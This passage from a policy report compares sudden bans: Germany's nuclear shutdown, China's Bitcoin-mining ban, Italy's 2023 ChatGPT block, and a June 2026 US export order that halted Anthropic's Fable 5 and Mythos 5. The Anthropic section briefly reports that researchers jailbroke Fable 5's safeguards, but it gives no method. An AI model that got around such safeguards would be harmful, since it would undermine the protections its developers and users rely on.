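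This gradual plan was not stable. A company could postpone a reactor's closure by running it less, as EnBW did with Neckarwestheim 1, its oldest remaining reactor. Only two reactors had closed under the plan by late 2010, when a new government led by Angela Merkel extended the lives of the other 17 by an average of 12 years. The companies had used the long transition to lobby for this extension.

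On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extension three days later. The next day she announced that the seven oldest German reactors would shut for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. None of the eight restarted. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close them permanently and to close the other nine by fixed dates between 2015 and 2022. The last three ran until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past their deadline, because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

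The sudden decision was therefore more durable than the negotiated one, contrary to the usual view. This was probably because Fukushima had turned most of the parties that supported nuclear power against it, leaving the companies with few allies, rather than because the decision was made quickly.

### What the courts made Germany pay for

Germany's 2011 shutdown needed almost no policing. Four companies ran the 17 reactors, inspectors already supervised every site, and nobody can secretly feed a reactor's output into the grid. Enforcing the shutdown mainly meant defending the decision in court.

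RWE, one of the four companies, sued over the order to shut its Biblis plant. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order was unlawful because the state had not given RWE a hearing before issuing it and had not shown that the legal conditions for a shutdown existed. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December. The haste did cause a legal defeat in this case, though a short hearing would have removed one of the two grounds.

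E.ON and EnBW obeyed similar orders without challenging them, and later claimed damages of about €380 million and €260 million. Regional courts dismissed both claims in 2016 because the companies could have avoided the losses by contesting the orders at the time. The rulings give companies a strong reason to sue immediately if a government orders a halt.

The permanent closures fared much better than the three-month moratorium. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld nearly all of the 2011 law. It held that parliament could respond to the public's changed view of nuclear risk even if Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. The companies had no right to compensation for the extra years they had gained in 2010 and lost in 2011. But the court required a remedy for two other losses:

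- **Unused allowances.** RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them.
- **Wasted investment.** Companies had spent money on their reactors between the extension and the moratorium because they relied on the extension.

The court let parliament choose whether to make up for the unused allowances with money, longer operating times or a guaranteed chance to sell them on fair terms. Parliament could therefore have paid less compensation by closing the reactors more slowly.

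Parliament first tried to provide a remedy in 2018, but Vattenfall brought a second challenge and won. In March 2021 the government and the companies settled for about €2.4 billion, and Vattenfall dropped a separate €4.7 billion claim at an international tribunal.

| Company | Payment (€ million) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Unused allowances |
| RWE | 880 | Unused allowances |
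| EnBW | 80 | Wasted investment |
| E.ON | 42.5 | Wasted investment |

### The cost to everyone else

The settlement is small compared with some estimates of what the closures cost the public. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used data on individual power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution, because coal-fired plants replaced much of the lost nuclear power. They conclude that the phase-out's benefits could exceed this cost only if one greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

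The estimate depends heavily on how many deaths one attributes to a given amount of pollution and on the money value one gives to each death. Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, well above the top of the later range.

Defenders of the phase-out dispute the comparison because they think leaving nuclear power encouraged Germany to build wind and solar plants faster, so a Germany that kept its reactors running would have had fewer of them. If so, the phase-out did less harm than the study estimates, although nobody can observe how much would have gone unbuilt. They also give more weight than the study does to a rare catastrophe and to the problem of storing nuclear waste. Even if both objections are right, the closures still led to deaths from coal smoke in the years just after 2011, when reactors shut down faster than they could be replaced.

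Another problem is that the study compares closing reactors with keeping them open, so its figure overstates the harm from acting suddenly. Under the 2002 plan, several of the eight reactors that shut in 2011 would have closed within a few years anyway, and the last of the other reactors would have closed at about the same time as they actually did. Only the pollution from the years by which closures were brought forward is due to speed. The rest is due to the decision to give up nuclear power at all, which is a matter of how strict the policy was.

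### Guns that nobody could count, reactors that nobody could hide

| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019–20 | Germany, 2011–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number covered | Unknown; the states guessed 1.5 million | Unknown; 54,910 to 240,000 | 17 |
| Handed in, modified or closed | About 640,000 | 61,332 | 17 |
| Compensation | A$304 million | NZ$102 million by December 2019 | €2.4 billion |
| Compliance | 40 to 80 per cent | Unknown | 100 per cent |

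Compensation served different purposes for guns and reactors. Gun owners could have hidden their guns, so the payments secured compliance that the police could not have enforced at a reasonable cost. Germany's power companies would have had to close their reactors with or without compensation, and the €2.4 billion they received, about €143 million per reactor, settled their legal claims. A large AI data centre is much more like a reactor, while a copy of a model's weights on a private computer is more like an unregistered rifle.

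When a few companies own most of a technology, a rule against it is easier to police but more expensive to defend in court. Hundreds of thousands of gun owners each had a few hundred dollars at stake, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit. Germany's reactors belonged to four power companies, which had billions at stake and could afford to spend ten years in court.

### Speed or reversal?

The breakdown of the settlement shows that little of Germany's bill came from speed alone. About 6 per cent of the total, consisting of the payments to EnBW and E.ON and a small part of RWE's, was for investments that the companies would not have made if the government had never extended the reactors' lives. That share is purely a cost of reversing policy.

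Most of the payment to RWE, about €860 million, was for the unused allowance of Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had not run since 1988. RWE had received the allowance in the original deal in return for dropping a lawsuit. It planned to use the allowance at other plants, but the 2011 law's fixed closing dates left them too little time. The loss did not come from a sudden shutdown, since the closing dates for RWE's remaining reactors were six to eleven years away.

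So the immediate closures account for at most Vattenfall's €1,425 million, or 59 per cent of the total. That money was for Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, two of the eight reactors that never restarted in 2011. Both had so much of their allowance left because they had stood idle for most of the time since technical failures in 2007. Parliament could still have closed them immediately and avoided much of this compensation by guaranteeing Vattenfall a fair price for its allowances from companies whose reactors were still running.

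The strongest evidence that reversal mattered more than speed is that the court awarded the companies nothing for the extra years they lost almost overnight, an average of 12 per reactor, because the extension was a recent political gift. The court did protect the 2002 allowances, because the companies had accepted the phase-out in exchange for them. If Germany had kept to its original plan, it would have owed the companies nothing, and the last reactor would still have closed at about the same time.

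## China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

After the authorities closed China's Bitcoin mining industry in the summer of 2021, many miners hid their machines or took them abroad, which Germany's power companies could not do with their reactors. The closures took a few weeks, but officials were still looking for miners in 2026.

### How mining resembles AI computing, and where it differs

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Its users' computers keep a shared record of payments, and miners compete to add the next batch by guessing numbers until a number passes a mathematical test. The winner receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the miners' combined rate of guessing, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

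Like frontier AI, large-scale mining uses thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a US government count of 137 mining sites with a total capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. It adds that a large, steady load does not by itself show that a building does AI computing. Mining hardware is also easy to move. Before the ban, miners took machines every year from Xinjiang, where most power came from coal, to Sichuan, where the rainy season made hydropower cheap. Rauchs (2021) reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 per cent during the wet season of 2020.

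Miners can avoid a ban in ways that frontier AI developers mostly cannot. Each mining machine guesses on its own, so an owner can spread a thousand of them over many small sites and switch them off and on at will. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, usually in what *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as a single high-performance cluster. The hardware also differs, as mining chips cannot train AI models.

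### The closures of 2021

The first to act was Inner Mongolia's regional government, which had energy-saving targets to meet. On 9 March 2021 it ordered existing mines to close by April, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). On 21 May a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a national crackdown on mining and trading. Reuters' *China vows to crack down on bitcoin mining, trading activities* (2021) described the crackdown as part of an effort to prevent financial risks. The committee gave no details, but TechNode (2021) reported within days that several companies had halted all or part of their Chinese operations.

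The provinces followed in June. On 9 June, officials in a Xinjiang development zone with some of the country's largest mines received an order to shut them by two o'clock that afternoon. The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down after China's crackdown* (2021) notes that the order relied on an existing regulation about energy use in investment projects. Qinghai closed its mines the same day, and Yunnan set a deadline of the end of June. Sichuan officials hesitated and met to discuss how closures would affect the local hydropower business. On 18 June, they told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the machines shut down early on Sunday, 20 June.

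The detailed national rules came only in September. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency) and ten other authorities banned new mines immediately but planned an "orderly exit" for existing ones, with timetables and electricity surcharges. By then the provinces had closed most of the large mines, so the written rules were more gradual than the closures had been. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, dated 15 September, declared business in virtual currencies illegal and made provincial governments responsible for stopping it.

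### How much mining stopped

The best-known estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, whose public series ends in January 2022. The last two rows of the table use figures from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor.

| Share of world hashrate | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
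| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 37.8% | 2.1% |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% |

China's share of bitcoin mining was falling well before the ban, but The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) notes that the decline may be exaggerated because Cambridge had added a mainly American source to its sample that February. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) shows a further drop from 44 per cent in April to 34 per cent in May, before most provinces had issued any orders.

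Nobody directly observes where miners are. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share out the rewards. A few pools tell the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance which countries their members' internet connections appear to come from. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, these pools cover only 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hashrate, most of them once had their headquarters in China, and members can disguise their location.

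The fall to zero was therefore only partly real. The world's total hashrate, which can be measured without knowing where miners are, dropped by 38 per cent in June 2021. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, points out that this roughly matches China's earlier share, so most Chinese machines must have stopped. But in August the same data gave Ireland and Germany a combined 9 per cent of world mining, although Cambridge knew of little or no mining in either country. At least some of that was probably Chinese miners hiding behind foreign connections.

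The rebound is just as doubtful. Reported Chinese mining went from nothing in August to 30.5 EH/s in September, or 22 per cent of the world total. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that anyone could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It suggests that many miners had carried on in secret and, as the shock wore off, felt safe enough to connect through servers in China again, where shorter delays cost them less revenue. If so, Chinese mining fell steeply in June and recovered over several months, and the figure of about 21 per cent is more believable than the one-month jump that led to it.

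Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on machine sales and the software the machines run, so the change of method may explain some of the difference between 21 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2025. Manufacturers' accounts provide a rough check. Canaan, a Chinese maker of mining machines, earned $125 million of its $165 million product revenue in North America in the last quarter of 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Canaan, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. China therefore accounted for at most 24 per cent of that revenue (40 ÷ 165). This upper limit is compatible with a Chinese industry of the size Hashrate Index describes.

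The shares also do not show a large increase in computing. In early June 2021 the network ran at about 150 EH/s, so a Chinese share of 44 per cent would have been about 66 EH/s. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China at about 145 EH/s in October 2025, more than twice as much. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so power use will have grown less and may not have grown at all.

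China's hashrate then fell by about a fifth, to about 115 EH/s by June 2026, while the world's fell by 9 per cent. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes China's losses partly to enforcement in Xinjiang. A low bitcoin price was also pushing miners everywhere to switch off older machines.

### Keeping the ban in force

The authorities found large mines through the electricity grid. After those closed, the search slowed. Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world's No.2 Bitcoin miner* (2022) describes officials looking for unusual power consumption and for internet addresses that connected to mining pools. One region had already opened a platform where the public could report mines, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). Ouyang's *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021) reports that in November 2021 the planning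 agency announced it would concentrate on industrial mines and on state-owned bodies that mined, and that it was considering punitive prices for miners who used cheap household power.

The national surcharge on electricity used for mining was 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, but Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, on top of an ordinary commercial price of about 0.7 yuan. A miner in Sichuan would have paid nearly four times the normal price (2.7 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 3.9). This kind of penalty needs no trial, but it works only on miners whom the power company has identified and who don't have their own power supply.

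Courts helped by refusing to enforce mining contracts. In one case, a Shanghai company sued for 5.3 million yuan because power failures had interrupted its mining. The court declared the contract void, although the parties had signed it in June 2020, a year before the crackdown. The Supreme People's Court published the case in 2023 as a model for other judges. Anyone who sold machines or rented a building to a miner now risked not being paid, even if the state never found the mine. The ruling also shows that earlier investments received little protection compared with the German reactors.

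Local governments were a harder problem. Remote areas had welcomed mining for the revenue, as Fortune (2021) reported, and a province with more hydropower, wind or solar power than its grid can use loses money when a large customer leaves. Unlike Kahan's reluctant enforcers, who sympathised with offenders, these governments had a financial reason to ignore them. The central government tried to change their incentives by making the ban on new mines one of the criteria for judging their energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). New data centres were meant to replace the provinces' lost revenue, according to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)*. In March 2022 the national anti-corruption agency warned that it was watching for corruption behind secret mines, and that some public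 servants were mining with state resources.

The ban also made secret mining more profitable. The Bitcoin network pays out new coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines take part. With 38 per cent of the hashrate gone, each remaining machine would earn on average about 1.6 times as much as before once the network had adjusted (1 ÷ 0.62). A miner who disobeyed the ban could therefore earn more as other miners complied. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, by contrast, widespread obedience makes breaking the law less attractive.

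China has had to keep enforcing the ban ever since. In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization required the city's data centres to inspect themselves and sign a pledge not to mine (*关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*, 2022). In February 2026 eight authorities replaced the central bank's 2021 notice with a new one, which repeats the instruction to find and close existing mines and to forbid new ones (Liao and Xia, *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, 2026).

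Reports of large raids may be unreliable. Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* (2026) describes a raid in Xinjiang that took 400,000 machines offline. MEXC's *Apakah 'tindakan keras' penambangan terbaru China hanya banyak FUD?*, an article in Indonesian, traces that number to a post on X. It also reports that North American pools lost about twice as much hashrate as Chinese pools at the time, and that most pools had nearly recovered by 18 December 2025.

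### Where the machines went

The world's hashrate had almost recovered by the end of 2021, and by February 2022 it had reached a record 248 EH/s. The ban therefore set back Bitcoin mining worldwide for only about six months.

China passed part of its enforcement burden to Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang and had a weaker grid. Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and received many of the machines. Its share of world mining more than doubled between April and August 2021. Repeated power cuts followed late that year, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Later restrictions included electricity rationing and compulsory sales of mined coins, according to Philpot. By June 2026 the country had about 15 EH/s, down from a peak of 27 in October 2021, and had dropped out of the top ten.

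The United States gained more and has kept it. American mining grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. More than half of it was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, where cheap power and favourable laws may have attracted miners. Not all of this growth came from China, since American mining had already risen by two-thirds in the first half of 2021.

The miners' move also weakened the environmental case for the ban. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) reports estimates by Sang and colleagues that a Chinese ban would cut the industry's global emissions by 0.2 per cent if the miners spread out in proportion to existing mining elsewhere, but raise them by 4.4 per cent if they went wherever moving was most profitable. Miners who left Sichuan in June gave up a season of hydropower, and many of them ended up using coal power in Kazakhstan.

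### Fast to impose, slow to maintain

China shut down most of its cryptocurrency mining industry, the world's largest, within about a month of the May announcement, mainly through orders to local officials and power companies. This seems like little effort for such a large change, though there are no accounts of what it cost. The ban was easy to enforce mostly because large mines were easy to find, the state controlled their electricity, and the owners had no realistic hope of overturning it in court. All of this would have been equally true of a ban phased in over three years.

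The ban's suddenness does not explain the later evasion very well either. In 2021, owners who had no time to ship their machines abroad probably went back to using them in secret. But even if every machine from before the ban had still been running in China in 2025, they would have supplied less than half of the country's 145 EH/s (66 ÷ 145 ≈ 46 per cent). People installed the rest when they already knew mining was illegal, because electricity was cheap, bitcoin was valuable and local officials often had reasons to ignore the mining. A gradual ban would not have changed those conditions.

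The ban's speed probably did more harm abroad than in China. A closure spread over two years would have sent machines to Kazakhstan more slowly and given its grid some time to prepare, but it would also have allowed two more years of mining on Chinese coal.

Most of China's later work came from having to maintain the ban. One order to a power company can close a large mine, but someone has to keep checking that it has not reopened as several small ones. A halt on frontier AI training might be as quick to start. Scattering would be less of a problem when monitoring AI chips, because the largest training runs need so many chips in one place, but the monitoring would still have to last as long as the halt.

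## Italy's block on ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT in Italy by writing to OpenAI, which switched the service off itself, whereas Chinese officials had closed mines by having the power cut. Access returned four weeks later, but the legal dispute continued for another three years.

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed customers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante learned of the fault from the press and began to investigate. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision on the case, puts the number of Italian users potentially affected at 440, out of about 1.8 million monthly users.

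### An order that OpenAI carried out

The Garante's president signed an emergency order alone on 30 March. The order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023), and the board did so on 8 April. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law, which allows a national authority to limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The GDPR had applied since 2018, so the Garante did not have to wait for the EU's AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating.

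According to Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, that it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing kept out children under 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to reply.

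The order barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, but nobody outside the company blocked the website. *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (Casilli, 2023) notes that Italians could still use ChatGPT after the Garante announced the order on 31 March. That evening Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, withdrew the service. He said OpenAI deferred to the Italian government, although it thought it was following all privacy laws (iubenda, 2023). Business Standard reported that the company also refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March.

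The Garante had very little to police because its order bound only OpenAI, not ChatGPT's users. Ignoring the order could have cost the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. OpenAI probably worried more about the rest of Europe, where every national authority applied the same law and could have issued a similar order.

### From a halt to a list of deadlines

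On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet, and two days later its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI met a set of demands by the end of the month, and gave it longer to meet two others. The table combines the nine demands in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) into seven.

| Demand | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
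|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Correct false information about people, or delete their data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
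| Stop relying on the user's contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users their age and exclude minors | 30 April | Excluded under-13s, but admitted older children who said a parent had agreed |
| Introduce proper age checks | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to run the checks |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices without the Garante's agreement |

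ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. The halt was short partly because the conditions for ending it were mild. The Garante had accused OpenAI of training its models without a legal basis, but it didn't ask the company to retrain or withdraw them. OpenAI could meet most of the demands by changing its website.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with forcing these changes. It adds that AI companies would not have set up offices in Europe without pressure from European regulators. That seems too strong in OpenAI's case. The company told the Court of Rome that it had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, and it had drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks in February. The block probably made OpenAI act sooner and do more than it had planned.

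On Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions, the Garante started near the top and moved down as OpenAI cooperated. Most of its work came after the block ended, and it had less success with the demands that fell due then. In May it objected that OpenAI had launched the information campaign without consulting it, and in June it told the company that its new plans for newspapers and television were inadequate. Letters about age checks continued into the autumn. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent measures, but it never restored the block.

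### Did Italian programmers produce less?

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study how losing ChatGPT affected programmers. Their data came from GitHub, a code-sharing website that records the time of every public action. They measured how activity changed in Italy after the block and subtracted the change in other European countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the block, activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in the other countries.

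In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

The 50 per cent fall applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. It is the estimated drop in their chance of publishing a release, meaning a version of a program ready for others to download, on a given day. That chance averaged 2.4 per cent, and the block lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to roughly 12 fewer people publishing a release each day (960 × 0.012).

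Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly in that group, and none of the four measures did among users without an organisation. If the block had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). The measures overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, and releases were Kreitmeir and Raschky's preferred measure of output. The fall may be real, but it doesn't show that Italian programmers did half as much work.

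In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a much larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before and after the block. The main measure was now whether a user did any productive work on GitHub that day, which included publishing a release. The chance of this was normally about 23 per cent. The study estimated that the block raised it by 0.6 percentage points, too small an effect to distinguish from zero.

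The only significant effect across all users was on closing "issues", which are bug reports and other tasks that programmers mark as finished. The daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 points, from an average of 1.4 per cent. Results also differed by experience, which the study judged by the age of a user's account:

- **Less experienced users** did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work rose by 1.9 points, though this result is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. A stronger result is that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.
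- **Experienced users** showed little change overall. When Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people working on the same projects, however, experienced Italians did slightly less than their foreign colleagues.

The improvement may have come because ChatGPT often gave faulty code and beginners lost time when they didn't notice the mistakes. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

Anyone who quotes the 50 per cent figure alone is therefore repeating a narrow result from a paper that its authors have replaced. The later study does not show that blocking AI is harmless either. It covers only a few days in 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant. Suddenly losing all such tools today could do much more harm.

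Both versions of the study found that Italians looked for ways around the block. Many searched for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the block, these searches rose by an estimated 52 points on Google's scale of 0 to 100. Some people also used Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Over the week, use of hidden entry points to Tor was about 9 per cent higher than expected, but ordinary Tor use barely changed.

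These figures do not show how many people got back into ChatGPT. But users who regained access did little to weaken the order, because the Garante wanted to change how OpenAI handled data. OpenAI still had to meet the Garante's demands before it could openly serve Italy again.

### A fine that came too late

The Garante's formal case moved much more slowly. It notified OpenAI of its charges on 26 January 2024 and fined the company €15 million on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order. About 38 per cent of the fine, or €5.68 million, was for failing to carry out the information campaign properly, and the Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount.

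A year later, on 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally handles the company's cross-border cases. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante notified its charges.

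The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. It had sent Ireland only the complaint about false information, which it regarded as a continuing breach. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. Under that opinion, an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority. The judge added that if jurisdiction depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the accusations before knowing whether the authority could bring them.

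The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take over the case. The Garante said in March that it needed to see the court's full reasoning before deciding whether to appeal. The reasoning became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026). The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal.

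### How long fast action lasts

The emergency order was not part of the lawsuit, so the annulment does not show that hasty measures fail in court. The Garante lost because it took too long to reach a final decision. On the court's reasoning, a decision before 15 February 2024 would have been within its powers, though OpenAI's other nine objections might still have defeated it. Italy's sudden order achieved most of its immediate aims before the slower decision was annulled, whereas German courts ruled against the sudden nuclear moratorium and upheld most of the slower law that followed.

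The Court of Rome did not rule on whether the emergency order was legally sound. OpenAI had a strong reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a judgment, because a long lawsuit could have kept ChatGPT out of Italy for much longer than four weeks.

Slower investigations elsewhere in Europe led to even less formal enforcement. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also investigated ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision about its launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The Irish authority had more success when it acted quickly in another case. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

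Italy would now find it harder to act alone against OpenAI. The GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures against a company based elsewhere in the EU, but only within its own territory and for no more than three months. A longer restriction generally requires a decision by the lead authority or at EU level.

The Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has lasted much longer than its block on ChatGPT. On 30 January 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data, two days after asking the company how it handled such data. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order was still in force in March 2026, more than 13 months later, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

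Both orders were sudden and were issued under the same law, so speed cannot explain why the block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks and the one on DeepSeek more than a year. OpenAI accepted the Garante's conditions in order to return, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. The DeepSeek ban also has limited reach because the company publishes its models' weights, so Italians can run them on their own hardware without sending it any data.

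## The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States government stopped two AI models run by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude chatbot. It did so much as the Garante had stopped ChatGPT, by writing to the company. The letter restricted only foreign users, but within hours Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone.

### Eighteen days in June

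Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*, officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and issued a formal order when that failed.

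| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models that night |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again |
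| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. The order ruled out compulsory licensing, but the Commerce Department then used a law written for exports to require one company to get a licence.

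### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The Commerce Department normally publishes new export controls as general rules. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

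Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to a foreign person anywhere. A foreign person was anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices.

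Anthropic could have applied for licences and kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to tell which users were American. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that a cloud service typically knows a customer's email address and internet connection but not their nationality, that a VPN can disguise a user's location, and that an American can pass the model's answers on to anyone. Anthropic was threatened with civil and criminal penalties for breaches and had no time to build a checking system, so the safest course was to cut off everyone.

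The order is one of the clearer cases of a rule being more disruptive because it took effect quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. With a few months' notice, it might have asked business customers to vouch for their staff, or individuals for identity documents. Many people would have refused and some would have lied, but the loss of service would have been smaller.

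Using nationality as the test did as much damage as the lack of notice. When Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, it exempted an attached list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company can check its customers against such a list in an afternoon, so an equally sudden order built around one would have kept the model running for at least some users from the first day.

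### Almost nothing to police

Anthropic obeyed in less than seven hours, although it thought the order was mistaken. In Becker's terms, detection was almost certain. The models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and anyone with an account could see whether they were still working. The company also had a great deal to lose, because it had just filed to go public and had recently been valued at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that it relied heavily on federal contracts.

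Users had no obvious way around the shutdown either. Italians could use a VPN to get back into ChatGPT, but no country had general access to Fable 5 during the shutdown.

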